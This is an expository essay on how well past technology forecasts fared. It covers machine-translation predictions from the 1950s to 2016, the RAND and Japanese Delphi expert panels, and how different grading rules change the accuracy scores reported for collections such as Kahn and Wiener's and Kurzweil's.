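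A forecast like ALPAC's can be partly self-fulfilling. Sponsors who read that there was no prospect of useful machine translation stopped funding research that might have shown otherwise. It is hard to say how much this slowed progress. Statistical translation came out of IBM's work on speech, which the cuts did not affect, and in the 1960s nobody had the computers or the collections of translated text that it needed. The cuts probably set back rule-based systems more.

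### Hutchins, Melby and Hofstadter

In 1999 John Hutchins, the field's leading historian, saw "little sign" that general-purpose systems would translate significantly better "for many years to come" (quoted in Smith 2001, in *Machine Translation*). He based this forecast on the slow progress of the commercial systems of the time. Google's service moved to statistical translation in 2007 and began moving to neural translation in 2016, so the forecast held for eight or seventeen years, depending on which change counts as significant. Either period could count as "many years".

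Hutchins had been less guarded in the mid-1990s. In *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, he wanted companies to tell their customers that machine translation "does not and cannot" produce acceptable results without revision. That was good advice for buyers in 1995, but "cannot" put no time limit on the claim. In the same paper he observed that statistical methods had disappeared for almost thirty years before IBM revived them, and concluded that researchers should never dismiss an approach merely because it had once proved inadequate.

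*Machine Translation* (2001), by the Translation Research Group led by the linguist Alan Melby at Brigham Young University, was written for customers who wondered whether computers would soon translate any text as well as people do, and faster and more cheaply. The group answered that this would not happen in the foreseeable future. Twenty-five years later, computers still do not translate every text as well as people do, and they fall short in Icelandic, for instance. But a customer in 2001 who wanted to know whether a computer would ever be good enough for news stories in major languages would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the answer.

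Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, tested Google's neural system for an essay in The Atlantic in January 2018. One test passage described a couple who have his and her versions of everything, including cars. In French the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, so the system produced the equivalent of "its car and its car" and lost the distinction between his and hers. A person who understood the passage would have found another way to say it. Hofstadter saw no fundamental reason why machines could not one day translate novels and jokes, but he thought they would first need ideas, emotions and experiences like a person's, and that this was extremely far away. In a 2023 interview he said that the new language models had badly shaken his beliefs about how far off such machines were.

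Hofstadter's forecast therefore depends on a condition that may be wrong. If a language model without emotions or experiences can translate the passage about the couple, his examples showed what one system got wrong in 2018 but are weak evidence of what a translator needs.

### Ross and Dorren

In early 2016, Alec Ross, a former adviser on innovation at the US State Department, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that in ten years a small earpiece would translate foreign speech into "your native language" almost as fast as the other person spoke. Gaston Dorren, a Dutch writer on languages, made the opposite forecast the next day in *A perfect Babelfish in 2026?*, a post on his blog, Language Writer. The title refers to the fish in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that translates for anyone who puts it in their ear.

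Dorren gave four reasons for disbelief:

- People had been making the same promise for over fifty years. He admitted that this proved nothing, but thought that it justified some scepticism.
- Computers had trouble understanding speech, especially in noise. He conceded that this was improving fast and that he was no judge of it.
- Current translations were mostly horrible. Google Translate had just turned a Dutch blog post into Spanish gibberish, and in his experience its quality had hardly changed for several years.
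- Above all, such programs worked only by statistics. They could not parse a sentence or understand it, so they could not tell whether the Dutch word *prijs* meant "price" or "prize".

He concluded that "barring a scientific breakthrough", someone would probably be making the same prediction again in ten years' time.

That September, Google began its switch to neural translation, which was a breakthrough by any reasonable definition, so Dorren's exception applied within about eight months. The breakthrough had already happened when he wrote. Researchers had published translation networks with attention in 2014, and in the 2016 TAUS article Federico already cited neural translation as an example of a breakthrough that makes people ask whether computers will replace translators. Dorren judged the future from the public service he used almost every day, which was about two years behind the research.

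By 2026, who was right depends on the definition:

- If Ross promised an earpiece that speaks a translation soon after the speaker, he was right. Apple added live translation to its AirPods in 2025.
- If "your native language" covers everybody, he was wrong, because such devices handle only a small share of the world's languages.
- If the earpiece has to match a professional interpreter, nobody has shown that it does. Translations of recorded speech were the weakest in the 2025 WMT contest, which favours Dorren.
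- The headline above Ross's article claimed that the language barrier was about to fall. It has not fallen, but newspapers usually write their own headlines.

Dorren's title also changed the question to whether the device would be "perfect", which Ross had not promised. Each would have won a bet on their own wording. Strictly, Dorren's forecast was neither right nor wrong, because it applied only if there was no breakthrough.

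His fourth reason did include a claim that others can check. He was convinced that Google Translate would not improve substantially without a grasp of grammar and some knowledge of the world. Within the year it improved a great deal, although nobody had programmed either into it. Dorren may have been wrong, since neural networks also work by statistics, or right, if the networks improved by learning enough grammar and knowledge from their training. Bar-Hillel, whose example "pen" is the English counterpart of Dorren's *prijs*, can also be judged either way.

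### Whether Bar-Hillel was refuted

The first of Bar-Hillel's three claims, that a translator has to know things about the world that are not in the text, has held up well. Yngve came to the same view in 1964, when he wrote that adequate translation would need a machine that could "understand" what it was translating. Nobody has found a way to choose between the two meanings of "pen" without something equivalent to knowledge of the objects' sizes.

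The second claim, that nobody could write all this knowledge down for a computer, has also held up in practice. In the 1980s many researchers built knowledge bases for translation by hand, but methods that learned from text took over.

Bar-Hillel was wrong in his third claim, that a computer therefore could not have the knowledge. He assumed that somebody would have to supply it fact by fact, but a large language model acquires it as a side effect of learning to predict text. The billions of sentences it learns from mention children, toys and puppies in pens that have walls, and ink in pens that people hold. A network trained to predict such sentences has absorbed something about the sizes of pens without anyone entering them. It also doesn't have to store an endless list of facts about chairs, which Bar-Hillel had pointed out people don't do either.

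This doesn't vindicate Weaver, who thought the words around "pen" would be enough. The story about John doesn't contain the answer, so the network relies on information from other texts in its training data.

If a current language model gets Bar-Hillel's sentence right, that is weak evidence that it can choose between a word's meanings, because textbooks have printed the sentence and its explanation for over sixty years and the model was probably trained on them. New sentences are a better test, such as one about a cello in a trunk, where the trunk could belong to a car, an elephant or a tree. The contest results are even better evidence, since systems could not beat professional translators on whole news articles if they regularly chose the wrong meaning.

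His last few per cent may still be out of reach. A hospital that needs every "not" in the right place would be wise to pay a person to check a computer's translation, as he advised. But the same hospital would also have a second person check a human translator's work, so the need for checking no longer makes machine translation different in kind from human translation.

Bar-Hillel's advice was good in practice for decades. Someone who followed it and began a career in translation in 1960 would have retired before computers rivalled professionals on any general kind of text. But he was wrong to extend his claim to everything "imaginable", because he had already imagined machines that learn to translate. Bar-Hillel (1959) even listed them among the basic problems that researchers should go on investigating.

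### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954 | Electronic translation in important areas of several languages | 1957–59 | Wrong; corrected output from one language by 1964 |
| Michigan scientist, about 1956 | Machine translation a fait accompli | About 1981–86 | Wrong, except for rough or narrow uses |
| Delavenay, 1960 | Translating machine "on our doorstep" | None | Wrong if it means within a few years |
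| Bar-Hillel, 1960 and 1962 | No machine equal to a qualified translator, soon or ever | None | Right for over fifty years; "never" wrong for some languages and texts |
| ALPAC, 1966 | No predictable prospect of useful machine translation | None | Right for decades about publishable text; soon wrong about rough text |
| Hutchins, 1999 | Little sign of significant advances for many years | None | Right for 8 or 17 years |
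| Melby's group, 2001 | No human quality on every text in the foreseeable future | None | Right so far |
| Kurzweil, 2011 | Good enough to replace most translators | 2029 | Open |
| Ross, 2016 | Earpiece that translates almost at once | 2026 | Right about the device, for some languages |
| Dorren, 2016 | No such earpiece, barring a breakthrough | 2026 | Void, because a breakthrough came |
| Van der Meer, 2016 | Computers better than translators, conceivably | 2026–36 | Open |
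| Waibel, 2016 | Super-human quality in some uses | 2026–36 | Arguably right already |
| Sima'an, 2016 | Most standard translation in major languages | Before 2036 | Open |
| Hofstadter, 2018 | Machines that translate like people extremely far off | None | Too vague to score |

Almost all the promises have a date, but the only declared limit with one is Dorren's, which he took from Ross. This makes the promises easier to judge in hindsight. Everyone could see in 1959 that Dostert had been wrong, but there was no particular year when Bar-Hillel could be shown to be wrong about "the foreseeable future". None of the fourteen forecasters gave a numerical probability, so it is impossible to tell whether any of them was well calibrated.

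### What the failures have in common

The experiment showed that a computer could translate certain sentences. Dostert's mistake was to treat this as evidence of how computers would handle other sentences, although his team had chosen the test sentences and written the rules to fit them. Hutchins thinks the field often repeated this mistake. In nearly every case, he writes, a new theory did less well on real translation than its first trials on small samples had suggested. Asking who chose the test sentences, and whether they were new to the system, would have exposed the problem in 1954.

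Bar-Hillel, Dorren and Hutchins made a different mistake. Each described the methods of the day accurately. Computers in 1960 lacked knowledge of the world, and Google Translate in early 2016 confused prices with prizes. But each then concluded, or came close to concluding, that no program could overcome such limits. Their descriptions stayed accurate only until the method changed.

These two mistakes do not explain every case. ALPAC extrapolated from careful measurements and allowed for a surprise, and its main mistake was about what people would find useful. Ross had no demonstration of a translating earpiece to extrapolate from and relied mainly on the growth of data and computing power. He got the date right without having to say which method would make the earpiece possible.

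These fourteen forecasts cannot show how often experts have been right about machine translation, because writers tend to repeat the boldest claims. Silberman collected his examples to illustrate "indefatigable optimism". Histories quote Dostert's "five, perhaps three, years" more often than the warning about the Russian book he gave on the same occasion. Hutchins notes that other research groups disparaged the whole demonstration. Two days after reporting the forecast, the Christian Science Monitor printed an editorial pointing out that 250 words were far from a whole language. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that Bar-Hillel had given up hope of a machine that could translate real literature. Oettinger (1963), who had worked on machine translation at Harvard and later sat on ALPAC, blamed the high hopes on "over-zealous propagandists" and on the wishful thinking of people who wanted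 translations.

People also remember the pessimists' forecasts selectively. They still quote Bar-Hillel's "box in the pen" example but have almost forgotten his forecast that people and computers would soon translate well together. Researchers who privately, and correctly, expected slow, steady improvement seldom said anything newsworthy.

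## Expert panels that looked twenty and thirty years ahead

The fourteen forecasters from Dostert to Hofstadter mostly spoke for themselves, and later writers chose which of them to quote. The organisers of an expert panel put the same questions to many specialists and publish all the results. Two large panel exercises are old enough to check. In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked six panels about the next fifty years. The Japanese government has asked experts about the next thirty years roughly every five years since 1971. Both used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed.

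### How a Delphi survey works

In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire in several rounds without meeting. In a face-to-face discussion, a good speaker or a famous professor can sway the others, and people dislike abandoning an opinion they have given in public. Delphi organisers therefore collect opinions privately, show everyone a summary of the group's answers, and invite them to reconsider.

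Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, explain how they did this at RAND. Olaf Helmer was the founder of futures studies who rejected Popper's strict standard for a prediction. Their panel on scientific breakthroughs answered four questionnaires, about two months apart:

1. Panellists listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years. The researchers merged the answers into 49 items.
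2. For each item, panellists gave the probability that it would arrive in each of several periods. From these figures the researchers worked out the year by which each person thought the chance had reached 50%, then the median and quartiles of those years.
3. The researchers announced the items on which the panel broadly agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. They returned 17 of the other items to the panel, sometimes reworded, and asked for a new date.
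4. For items still in dispute, panellists saw the majority's opinion and the minority's reasons, and gave the years by which they were 50% and 90% sure.

One of the 49 items was "chemical control over heredity". The panel's dates for it moved like this:

| Round | Median | Quartile range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1993 | 1982–2033 | 51 years |
| Third | 2000 | 1989–2015 | 26 years |
| Fourth | 2000 | 1990–2010 | 20 years |

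The median moved by only seven years, while the range shrank by more than half. But the question had also changed, and by the end it was about whether doctors could correct some hereditary defects by modifying genes, regardless of social acceptance. Gordon and Helmer could only conjecture that the clearer wording had helped to narrow the range, since some panellists had also left and others had joined.

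A minority thought the treatment would take longer or never come, because doctors would have to treat the foetus in the womb, where they could not reach it. In 2000 a team in Paris reported that it had corrected an inherited immune deficiency in babies by modifying cells from their bone marrow, so the median forecast was very accurate. The obstacle the minority identified was real, but it applied only to treatment before birth.

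Other medians were much less stable. For the popular use of drugs that change personality, the median moved from 2050 in the second round to 2000 and finally to 1983 as the researchers made the wording more precise.

Across all the repeated questions, the final quartile range was typically about five-eighths as wide as the first. Gordon and Helmer described the feedback as a mild, anonymous form of social pressure, and the agreement it produced did not guarantee accuracy. The space panel agreed closely about the next fifteen years, probably because its members knew the official timetables, yet the summary for 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. The population panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, well below an extrapolation of past growth, but the actual population was about 6.1 billion.

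### What the RAND panels expected of translation

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the respondents worked for RAND or advised it. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel completed about fifteen questionnaires per round, so each median is based on a small group.

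Two panels gave a date for machine translation. The science panel put "automated language translators" fourth among its 31 breakthroughs, just after new materials for very light construction (1971). A later version of the chart dates the translators to 1972. The automation panel considered a more demanding item, an automatic translator with "correct grammar". Its median date fell between those for computer tracking of all aircraft (1974) and widespread use of computers in management decisions (1979). In their picture of 1984, Gordon and Helmer wrote that translating machines would be improving communication around the world. Two years after they published this forecast, ALPAC saw no predictable prospect of useful machine translation.

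The first forecast set no standard of quality. If any translation system counts, it was true before it appeared, since the US Air Force was already running one in 1964. If it referred to a translator that people could rely on, 1972 was decades too early. The second forecast named a standard, which Canada's Météo met for weather reports in 1976. Systems that wrote mostly grammatical sentences on any subject came only with neural translation, about forty years after the panel's date.

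Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions, perhaps most, were ambiguous, and regretted asking for the date of things that were bound to come gradually. They also conceded that not every panellist was competent on every item. ALPAC had an advantage over their panel because its members had measured the output of actual systems.

The automation panel also had an item about artificial intelligence in general. It was first worded as computers "becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and the upper quartile for that was "never". The researchers changed it to a machine that could understand standard IQ tests, with questions in English and sometimes diagrams, and score above 150. The median was then 1995, and 1990 in the last round, with a quartile range of 1984 to 2000. The panel was more confident about this checkable question than about the vague one, but no computer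 could do this in 1990 or in 2000. Programs that answer all kinds of questions in plain English, with diagrams, appeared only in the 2020s.

### How precision and confidence change with distance

The RAND researchers plotted the width of the quartile range against the distance of the median date. On average the two were about equal, and the median lay about a third of the way along the range. So if the median for an event is x years ahead, the quartiles are typically at

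2x/3 and 5x/3 years ahead.

If a panel in 2026 followed this pattern and had a median of 2046 for the short-story test, the middle half of its forecasts would run from roughly 2039 to 2059. The year by which individual panellists were 90% sure was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they were 50% sure, so someone who gave an even chance by 2046 would be 90% sure only by about 2062.

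These ratios describe only the experts' opinions, so they would be the same even if every median were wrong. They are still a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know a distant date to within a year or two, because RAND's experts disagreed by much more than that.

Some of the uncertainty came from government decisions rather than from science. The weapons panel estimated when each system would be ready if the government carried on as usual, and again if it started a crash programme. For more than half of the systems, the panel thought a crash programme would at least halve the time needed. When panellists had to guess whether there would be one, their forecasts were typically 30% less precise. A 1960s forecast about machine translation likewise depended on whether the American government would keep funding research, which it soon largely stopped doing.

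Publishing a forecast can also change what happens. One panellist objected that this would trap a forecaster in a circle, and Gordon and Helmer answered with some algebra. Let f(x) be the probability of an event after people have heard that its probability is x. The forecaster then needs a number for which

f(x) = x

Suppose that a shortage of translators in 2046 has a 60% chance if nobody forecasts one, and that every ten percentage points in the published forecast lower that chance by two points because more students train as translators. If the published forecast is x, the chance of a shortage is f(x) = 0.6 − 0.2x. The forecaster should publish 50%, because 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. An accurate forecast is therefore possible even though publishing it changes the chance of a shortage, but calculating it requires knowing how people will react, and forecasters seldom know that.

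Breakthroughs were harder to forecast. To identify them, the first questionnaire asked what the world needed, on the assumption that need leads to invention. The answers listed goals but hardly any new methods for reaching them. Gordon and Helmer accepted that their study "cannot hope to uncover the unexpected, spectacular, unanticipated breakthroughs" and could only narrow down the dates of developments that people could already extrapolate from the present. They agreed with Popper on this, but still thought the study worthwhile because governments plan decades ahead with or without a careful forecast.

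### Japan's surveys and how they turned out

Japan's surveys are much larger than RAND's. The first, in 1971, covered 644 topics and drew 2,482 responses, and the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149 topics. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the surveys since the fifth and now questions experts in two rounds. The twelfth survey covered some 836 topics up to 2055, according to NISTEP's *Request for Cooperation with the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024).

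Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports how the first five surveys turned out. In about 2009, twelve panels of experts classified the old topics as fully realised, partly realised or not realised. About 70% were fully or partly realised. A Japanese research foundation separated the two groups, as they stood about twenty years after each survey, in the Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011):

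| Survey | Topics | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Weighted by the number of topics, these figures come to about 18% fully and 53% partly realised. Three-quarters of the successes were therefore partial.

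The share of fully realised topics fell with every survey. The experts may have become worse at forecasting, but the later surveys also included more topics in basic science. Yokoo also found that more topics are fully realised as time passes, but about 30% remain unrealised however long the assessors wait.

The judges were experts from the same institute's next survey, and no outsider checked their verdicts. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) was a later, more careful assessment of the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Its researchers looked for published evidence whenever a topic seemed to have come true, and asked a network of experts about topics they could not judge objectively. They did this work for NISTEP, which published its own review of old topics, Kurogi and Yokoo's *Evaluation of long-term perspectives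 on S&T*, in August 2023.

### Why "partly realised" flatters the score

The assessors in 2009 counted a topic as partly realised if some of its content had come true, or if it had come true from some points of view but not all. In 1992, experts expected artificial intelligence that imitated the brain's thought processes by 2017. The assessors marked this partly realised in 2009, five years before neural networks gave their first strong results in translation. Almost any research programme on the subject would have met such a generous standard. By the same rule, "automated language translators" would have counted as partly realised in 1964 and in every year since.

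Whether the experts were too optimistic depends on whether partly realised topics count as having come true. Their forecast dates were typically 15 to 20 years ahead, so if those dates were right on average, somewhat more than half of the topics should have come true after twenty years. Only 10% to 28% were fully realised, which would make the experts far too optimistic. Including partly realised topics raises the figure to 64% to 84%, which would make them accurate or even a little cautious.

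Yokoo also notes that the assessors did not compare the forecast year with the actual year, because the actual year was often hard to establish. A topic forecast for 1985 that arrived in 2005 therefore counted as a success. The 70% figure shows that Japanese experts were good at choosing goals that people would reach, at least in some form, within a few decades, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of their dates. The experts also chose the topics themselves, and a list with more easy goals would have scored higher.

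### Topics that came late and topics that came early

Some goals moved further away with every survey. The forecast dates for a way to stop cancer from spreading through the body were:

| Survey | Forecast date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |

Later surveys have two dates because two panels, one on medicine and one on life science, considered the same topic. In the ninth survey, experts expected a suitable drug to exist by 2023 and to be in general use by 2032. For more than thirty years, the forecast date was usually 15 to 20 years away. The experts may have had good reasons each time, but it would have helped a reader in 1992 to notice that the date had moved 14 to 18 years later in the 15 years since 1977. The forecast date for computer control of city traffic also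 slipped, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth.

Other topics came sooner than expected. In the fifth survey, 13 topics arrived more than five years early, though the assessors classified all 13 as only partly realised. Nine were in life science or medicine, such as gene therapy for a range of hereditary diseases. Of 46 life science topics that the experts had expected after 2010, the assessors judged that 29 had been fully or partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two had. The experts' forecasts were too late in life science but not in the other two fields, and it would have been hard to predict that difference in 1992. Forecasts about translation have erred in both directions. RAND's panels expected good grammar decades too early, but many specialists in 2014 did not expect neural systems to take over within two years.

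Cloning is the clearest case of a breakthrough that a panel missed. Late in 1996 or early in 1997, experts in the sixth survey were asked when it would become possible to clone livestock from an ordinary body cell, and their median answer was 2015. In February 1997, just after they had answered, scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a seven-month-old sheep cloned in this way. The median was about eighteen years too late, and Dolly had probably been born before the experts filled in the questionnaire. Dorren similarly judged machine translation in 2016 without knowing what researchers had already built.

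In 1971, experts in the first survey expected a similar technique for laboratory animals by 2000. Their forecast was better than the one made after twenty-five more years of research, perhaps because specialists in the 1990s knew of more obstacles.

Yokoo blames the median for part of the failure, since it can hide a minority who are right. Suppose that ten of 100 experts know the Scottish group's work and say 1998, while the other 90 give dates around 2015. The median and the lower quartile are then both about 2015, because ten people are fewer than a quarter of the group, and the published table would not reveal the ten early answers. The second round can make this worse, because the ten see that nearly everybody disagrees with them, and some may change their answers.

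Gordon and Helmer had foreseen this objection. They answered that dissenters could give their reasons and persuade the others, but admitted that they had not pressed hard enough for reasons. Yokoo and Koshiba report in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the second round of Japan's tenth survey changed the median for about a fifth of the topics, generally to a more cautious date two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed for about half of the topics, to around five years. Someone looking for early signs of a breakthrough would learn more from the earliest dates given in the first round, and the reasons for them, than from the final median.

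### Asking about goals and asking about methods

The experts did best when they described what people would be able to do. In 1971 they forecast a worldwide network for booking travel and hotel rooms by 1980, and direct access to foreign databases by 1987. They did not mention the internet, which eventually provided both. MacIntyre's argument about the wheel does not rule out such forecasts, because experts can describe a service without inventing the technology behind it.

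Topics that named a technology were more likely to fail because a different technology could take its place. In 1992 the experts expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to reach almost every country by 2004, but other technology replaced it. Optical cards for storing digital books failed for the same reason. In a passage on communications and electronics, Yokoo reports that new alternatives explain about 30% of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys. These forecasts counted as failures even though people often got what they had wanted in another way.

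The same would have happened with translation. Suppose a panel in 1977 had forecast that by 2000 computers would translate through a universal intermediate language, the approach Weaver had thought most promising. Assessors in 2009 would have marked the forecast unrealised, even though millions of people were using Google Translate. If the panel had instead forecast when an ordinary person could get the gist of a foreign newspaper by computer, the assessors would have marked that forecast realised. The panel could have made it without knowing anything about statistical translation, though its median forecast could still have been wrong by twenty years.

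## Old technology and AI forecasts scored after the fact

The organisers at RAND and in Japan asked chosen experts for dates, but most old forecasts come from books, magazines and official reports whose writers did not expect anyone to check them. A few researchers have collected and graded such forecasts. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true.

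General technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the subject of the forecast made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. The forecasters were clearly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than the technology itself. On that evidence, a forecast of how well computers will translate in 2046 deserves more trust than a forecast of how many translators will still have jobs.

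### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The most famous list of old technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn had been a nuclear strategist at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that studied the long-term future. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" by the end of the century.

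Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight technologists and futurists grade all 100 forecasts from *The Year 2000*. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, lists the marks they used: 1 for "Bingo", 2 for "Okay", 3 for "Not Yet", 4 for "Oops" and 5 for "What?" A forecast passed if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, for hours or for months, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

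If five judges mark a forecast "Okay" and three mark it "Not Yet", the average score is 2.4 and the forecast fails, although most of the judges thought it had come true. If four mark it "Bingo" and four mark it "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and it passes.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but a second list in the book makes that unlikely. They called the 25 "less likely" innovations on that list even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought each innovation on the first list was more than 83% likely. They were right about half as often as that. Untrained people answering hard general-knowledge questions do better, since they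 are usually right 70 to 80% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure.

### How the grading decides the score

Other collections have scored anything from 14% to 89%, and the grading rules account for much of the difference.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 statements about military technology in 2020. The two authors worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. Their sources, all from the 1990s, were a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book on the future of warfare, the papers of an Army planning project and a thriller by an intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), mostly in their own fields. Kott and Perconti reported three scores for the same list:

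- The average grade was 0.76.
- 81% of the statements were at least half true.
- 89% described a line of research that was still active and promising.

The figures also imply a stricter score of about 70%, the share of statements that were entirely true. All four numbers are correct, but the highest includes weapons that nobody had yet built.

The standard for "entirely true" was fairly easy to meet. A single tested prototype anywhere in the world was enough, and a technology that had arrived ten years early counted as a success. Kott and Perconti did not require that any army had adopted the technology, which was sensible because armies often wait for a war before buying a new weapon. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available".

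Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 would therefore have had to come true between 2004 and 2016. About 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead met this test, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did. Kott and Perconti, who report these figures, add that Fye and colleagues excluded forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers. The 14% and the 76% therefore have no horizons in common. The 14% also measures whether a technology arrived at about the right time, while the 76% measures whether it existed at all by the deadline.

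Open Philanthropy commissioned Mullins (2018) to repeat the exercise for forecasts at least ten years ahead, with a target of 400 or more. The results disappointed Muehlhauser because the timing rule produced some odd verdicts. In 1978, someone forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, which most people would call a near miss. But the forecast failed because the share had reached 55% in 1985, five years early, and the rule allowed an error of only 30% of the twelve-year horizon, or 3.6 years. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that space stations on Earth would have in 1985, but it failed because the antennas had been in place since 1972.

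Forecasts that came true late or were worded vaguely can change a score just as much. Suppose a researcher finds 100 old forecasts, of which 30 came true on time, 15 came true late, 35 have not come true, and 20 are too vague to judge.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Late and vague forecasts both count as failures | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Drop the vague ones; late counts as failure | 30 of 80 | 38% |
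| Drop the vague ones; late counts as success | 45 of 80 | 56% |
| Late and vague forecasts both count as successes | 65 of 100 | 65% |

An admirer and a critic could each choose a defensible rule and report scores that differ by a factor of two.

Readers can differ even on how many forecasts a text contains. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* grades an AI forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, then an AI researcher, published in 2021. The evaluator found 33 predictions. A language model found 29, of which the evaluator accepted 23, including two he had missed.

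Graders have disagreed most about Ray Kurzweil's record. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor forecast the technology of 2009 and 2019. He later graded 147 of his forecasts for 2009 and called 115 (78%) entirely correct and three wrong. A strict outside grader, who used a different list, gave him 7%. Volunteers grading for Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, judged about half of the 2009 forecasts right and half wrong.

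One of those forecasts was that people would commonly use telephones that translated between many pairs of languages. That was false in 2009. Google released an experimental version for English and Spanish in 2011, and Samsung built live translation into ordinary phone calls in 2024. Kurzweil was two or fifteen years too early, depending on which of these counts.

### Results by field

On his blog, *Cold Takes*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, describes asking the consultancy Arb Research to grade the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted a sample of people who had thought seriously about technology but were not famous for having been right. The predictions looked between 30 and more than 50 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35% of the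 time. Leech (2022) wrote in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". The press had praised Asimov's 1964 forecast for 2014 as highly accurate when it came due, based on its best examples.

Kott and Perconti also cite Parente and Anderson-Parente's study of mental-health care. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine developments would occur within thirty years and nine would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in twenty.

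| Collection | Forecasts | Years ahead | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, graded by Albright | 100 | Up to 33 | About 45% |
| Asimov and Clarke, graded by Arb | Not comparable | 30 to 50 or more | About 50% each |
| Heinlein, graded by Arb | Not comparable | 30 to 50 or more | About 35% |
| Mental-health care | 18 | 30 | 72% |
| Military technology, Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20 to 29 | 76% |
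| Technology in general, Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Up to 10 | 38% |
| The same collection | | 11 or more | 14% |

The differences in accuracy between fields are more consistent across these studies than overall accuracy is. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Among the military forecasts, those about sensing, communication, cyber warfare and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data.

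Albright's explanation is that by 1967 the capabilities of computers and communication equipment had been rising, and their costs falling, for some time. A forecaster who expected this to continue would have been right about a great deal. This supports forecasts that translation will become cheaper and more widely available, since both depend partly on the price of computing. It gives less support to forecasts about the quality of translation, because most of the successful forecasts were about machines that collect, send and display information. When RAND's panel forecast a machine that could understand an IQ test, it was decades too early.

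The military comparison also has a flaw. Its list includes a forecast that an electromagnetic gun would operate on a gunship and another that no such gun would be available on ground or air platforms, as well as a similar pair about laser weapons. At most one forecast in each pair can be right, so these four items pulled the average for line-of-sight weapons, which was 0.50, towards one half.

Kott and Perconti calculated that chance would produce this wide a gap between the two groups less than once in 200 times. But their calculation treats the 81 forecasts as independent, even though all of them come from a few American authors writing in the same decade about the same year. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points out that long-range forecasts may share errors, because the speed of economic growth or a change in international relations affects many of them at once. For example,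 a small increase in military spending on drones could have made a dozen of these forecasts come true together.

### Results by horizon

Most evidence supports the common assumption that forecasts become less accurate as the horizon grows. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and 2019 are a useful test because he made both sets in the same book. Armstrong divided the 2019 forecasts into 105 statements and had 34 volunteers grade them. The volunteers judged more than half to be plainly false, a much worse result than for the 2009 forecasts.

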